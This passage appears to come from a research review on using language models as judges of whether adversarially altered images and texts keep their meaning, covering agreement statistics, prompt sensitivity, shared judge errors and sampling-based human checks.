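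GPT-4 also helped to decide which images were still valid. An image needed only two correct answers, or one confident correct answer, so an extra rater could only increase the number of valid images. With human raters alone, the same rule would have left at least 727 images invalid. If the rule had required a majority for the original label, adding GPT-4 could have caused valid images to be rejected, because its mistakes would have counted against images that people recognised.

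Both models are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer ones on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

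Consistency across close variants matters here because a rater of adversarial examples mostly sees close variants of ordinary inputs. But Kelly and colleagues built their questions from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, and they didn't test attacked images. Their results are a reason for caution, but they don't show how a current model would rate AdvPP's pictures. Fazlija and colleagues have published their images and ratings, so this would be easy to test.

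### Models that judge whether two texts are equivalent

Counting shared words is a poor test of meaning. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which can be the same answer to a question but share no words. A language model can match such answers, and many papers now use one as a judge. They usually report how often the model agrees with people, but high agreement can be misleading.

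In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o and three expert annotators judged whether altered questions could still be answered reliably with the original correct answer. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 94% of the time, but it found a problem in only 5 of 2,400 questions. If the questions the annotators checked were typical, a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them about as often, and nearly all the disagreements were questions that they rejected and GPT-4o approved. When almost every case is acceptable, a judge can have high overall agreement even if it misses most of the bad cases, so researchers need to know how many bad cases it approves.

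*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* provides a better check. Its judge graded answers to questions about images, and people graded 300 of them without seeing its verdicts. The judge and the people agreed on 99%, with a kappa of 0.98, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A kappa that high implies that the sample contained plenty of both right and wrong answers. In all three disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted. If about half of the 300 answers were wrong, the true rate of accepting a wrong answer could still be as high as 2%. The judge was also given the correct answer, which makes grading easier than deciding whether two arbitrary texts mean the same thing.

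The check also has to use adversarial text. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests a small judge model on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had scored for similarity. That is a reasonable test for ordinary paraphrases, but nobody chose those pairs to fool a model. Morris and colleagues also objected to the word "similar", because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

A judge's verdict can depend on the wording of its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to several judges and found that their verdicts were often inconsistent. When annotators rated whether pairs of instructions asked for the same evaluation, the average score was 76 out of 100, so most of the rewordings kept the task the same, though a few may have changed it slightly. Researchers can guard against inconsistent verdicts by choosing the wording in advance and reporting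 how much the results change with a few alternatives.

A larger judge may not help much. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* compared a model with 4 billion parameters to one with 235 billion and found that their accuracy differed by 1.4% on average. The smaller model was usually stricter and rejected some less obvious rewordings. For screening, discarding good examples is a better kind of mistake than letting bad ones through.

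### When the judge has the same weaknesses as the model

A model used as a judge may make the same mistakes as the model being tested. Suppose a classifier's prediction changes on 100 altered reviews, and people would say that 70 of those reviews keep their original label, which makes them real errors. If the judge mislabels half of the 70 in the same way, the researchers will conclude that those labels changed and throw out 35 real errors as invalid.

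The reverse can also happen. If an edit adds a "not" that both the classifier and the judge miss, the judge will mark the label as unchanged, and the classifier's old answer will count as correct. Both mistakes make the classifier look more robust than it is.

If an attack uses the judge as a filter, the judge's errors help the attack instead. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 20% of edits that change the label. If its mistakes are independent and an attack tries ten such edits, there is a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance that the judge will accept at least one.

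For images, the attack may directly fool a model that replaces the raters. *Grounding-Driven Attack* targets vision-language models that the attacker can't access, so its perturbations could easily also fool a vision-language model used as the judge.

Using a different model as the judge reduces the risk of favouritism. In *PTEB* (2025), Gemma 3 both wrote paraphrases and judged whether they kept the original meaning. To check for bias, the researchers had three other models judge Gemma's paraphrases, and all three gave high scores. Gemma had also rated its own paraphrases 4.26 out of 5, slightly below the 4.44 and 4.39 it gave to those of two other models. This is good evidence against simple favouritism, but it can't rule out mistakes that all four judges share, which only people could reveal.

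If researchers average human and model ratings together, readers can't tell whether the models rate differently from people. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) alters images and texts so that others can't use them to train models. Three experts and three commercial models rated 60 altered pairs on a three-point scale, and the paper reports the average of all six. An average of 2.5 could mean that the experts and models roughly agreed, or that the models all gave 3 and the experts all gave 2. The paper could have reported separate averages without collecting any more ratings.

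A good enough automatic judge would also make the test unnecessary. Tramèr and colleagues prove in Lemma 4 that a distance measure that always agreed with people about labels would amount to a perfect classifier. Likewise, a model that labeled every altered image as people do would be the robust classifier researchers are trying to build.

### Automatic screening with human checks

An imperfect judge can still be useful if people check a sample of its decisions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) used language models to remove paraphrases that changed a question, then had five annotators check whether the remaining pairs asked "the exact same thing". Agreement was above 92% on all four datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it rose from 92.4% to about 97.7% when the researchers kept only paraphrases that every judge had accepted. The paper's main finding, that models answer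 equivalent questions inconsistently, also held under this stricter filter, so bad paraphrases can't have been the main cause.

This approach is sound for building a clean set of test examples, since discarding some good ones does little harm. It is riskier for measuring how often an attack preserves the label, because the examples the judge rejects also count toward that rate. In that case, people need to check some of the rejected examples too.

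Suppose an attack produces 1,000 altered texts and a judge accepts 800. People label 200 of the accepted texts, chosen at random, and find that 95% kept their label. They also label 50 of the 200 rejected texts and find that 40% did. The estimate for the whole set is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%.

This takes 250 labelled texts instead of 1,000, and the margin of error is about 3.6 points. Labelling 250 texts at random without a judge would give about 4.5 points. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the percentages come from people's labels.

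A model judge doesn't reduce the amount of human labeling needed when it can't separate good cases from bad ones, as with GPT-4o on AdvPP. It reduces labeling only a little when researchers want to show that failures are very rare, because people must then check hundreds of accepted examples however good the judge is. If the attacker picks the most effective of several versions, people have to label the versions the attacker picked, because a judge that does well on typical versions may do badly on those.
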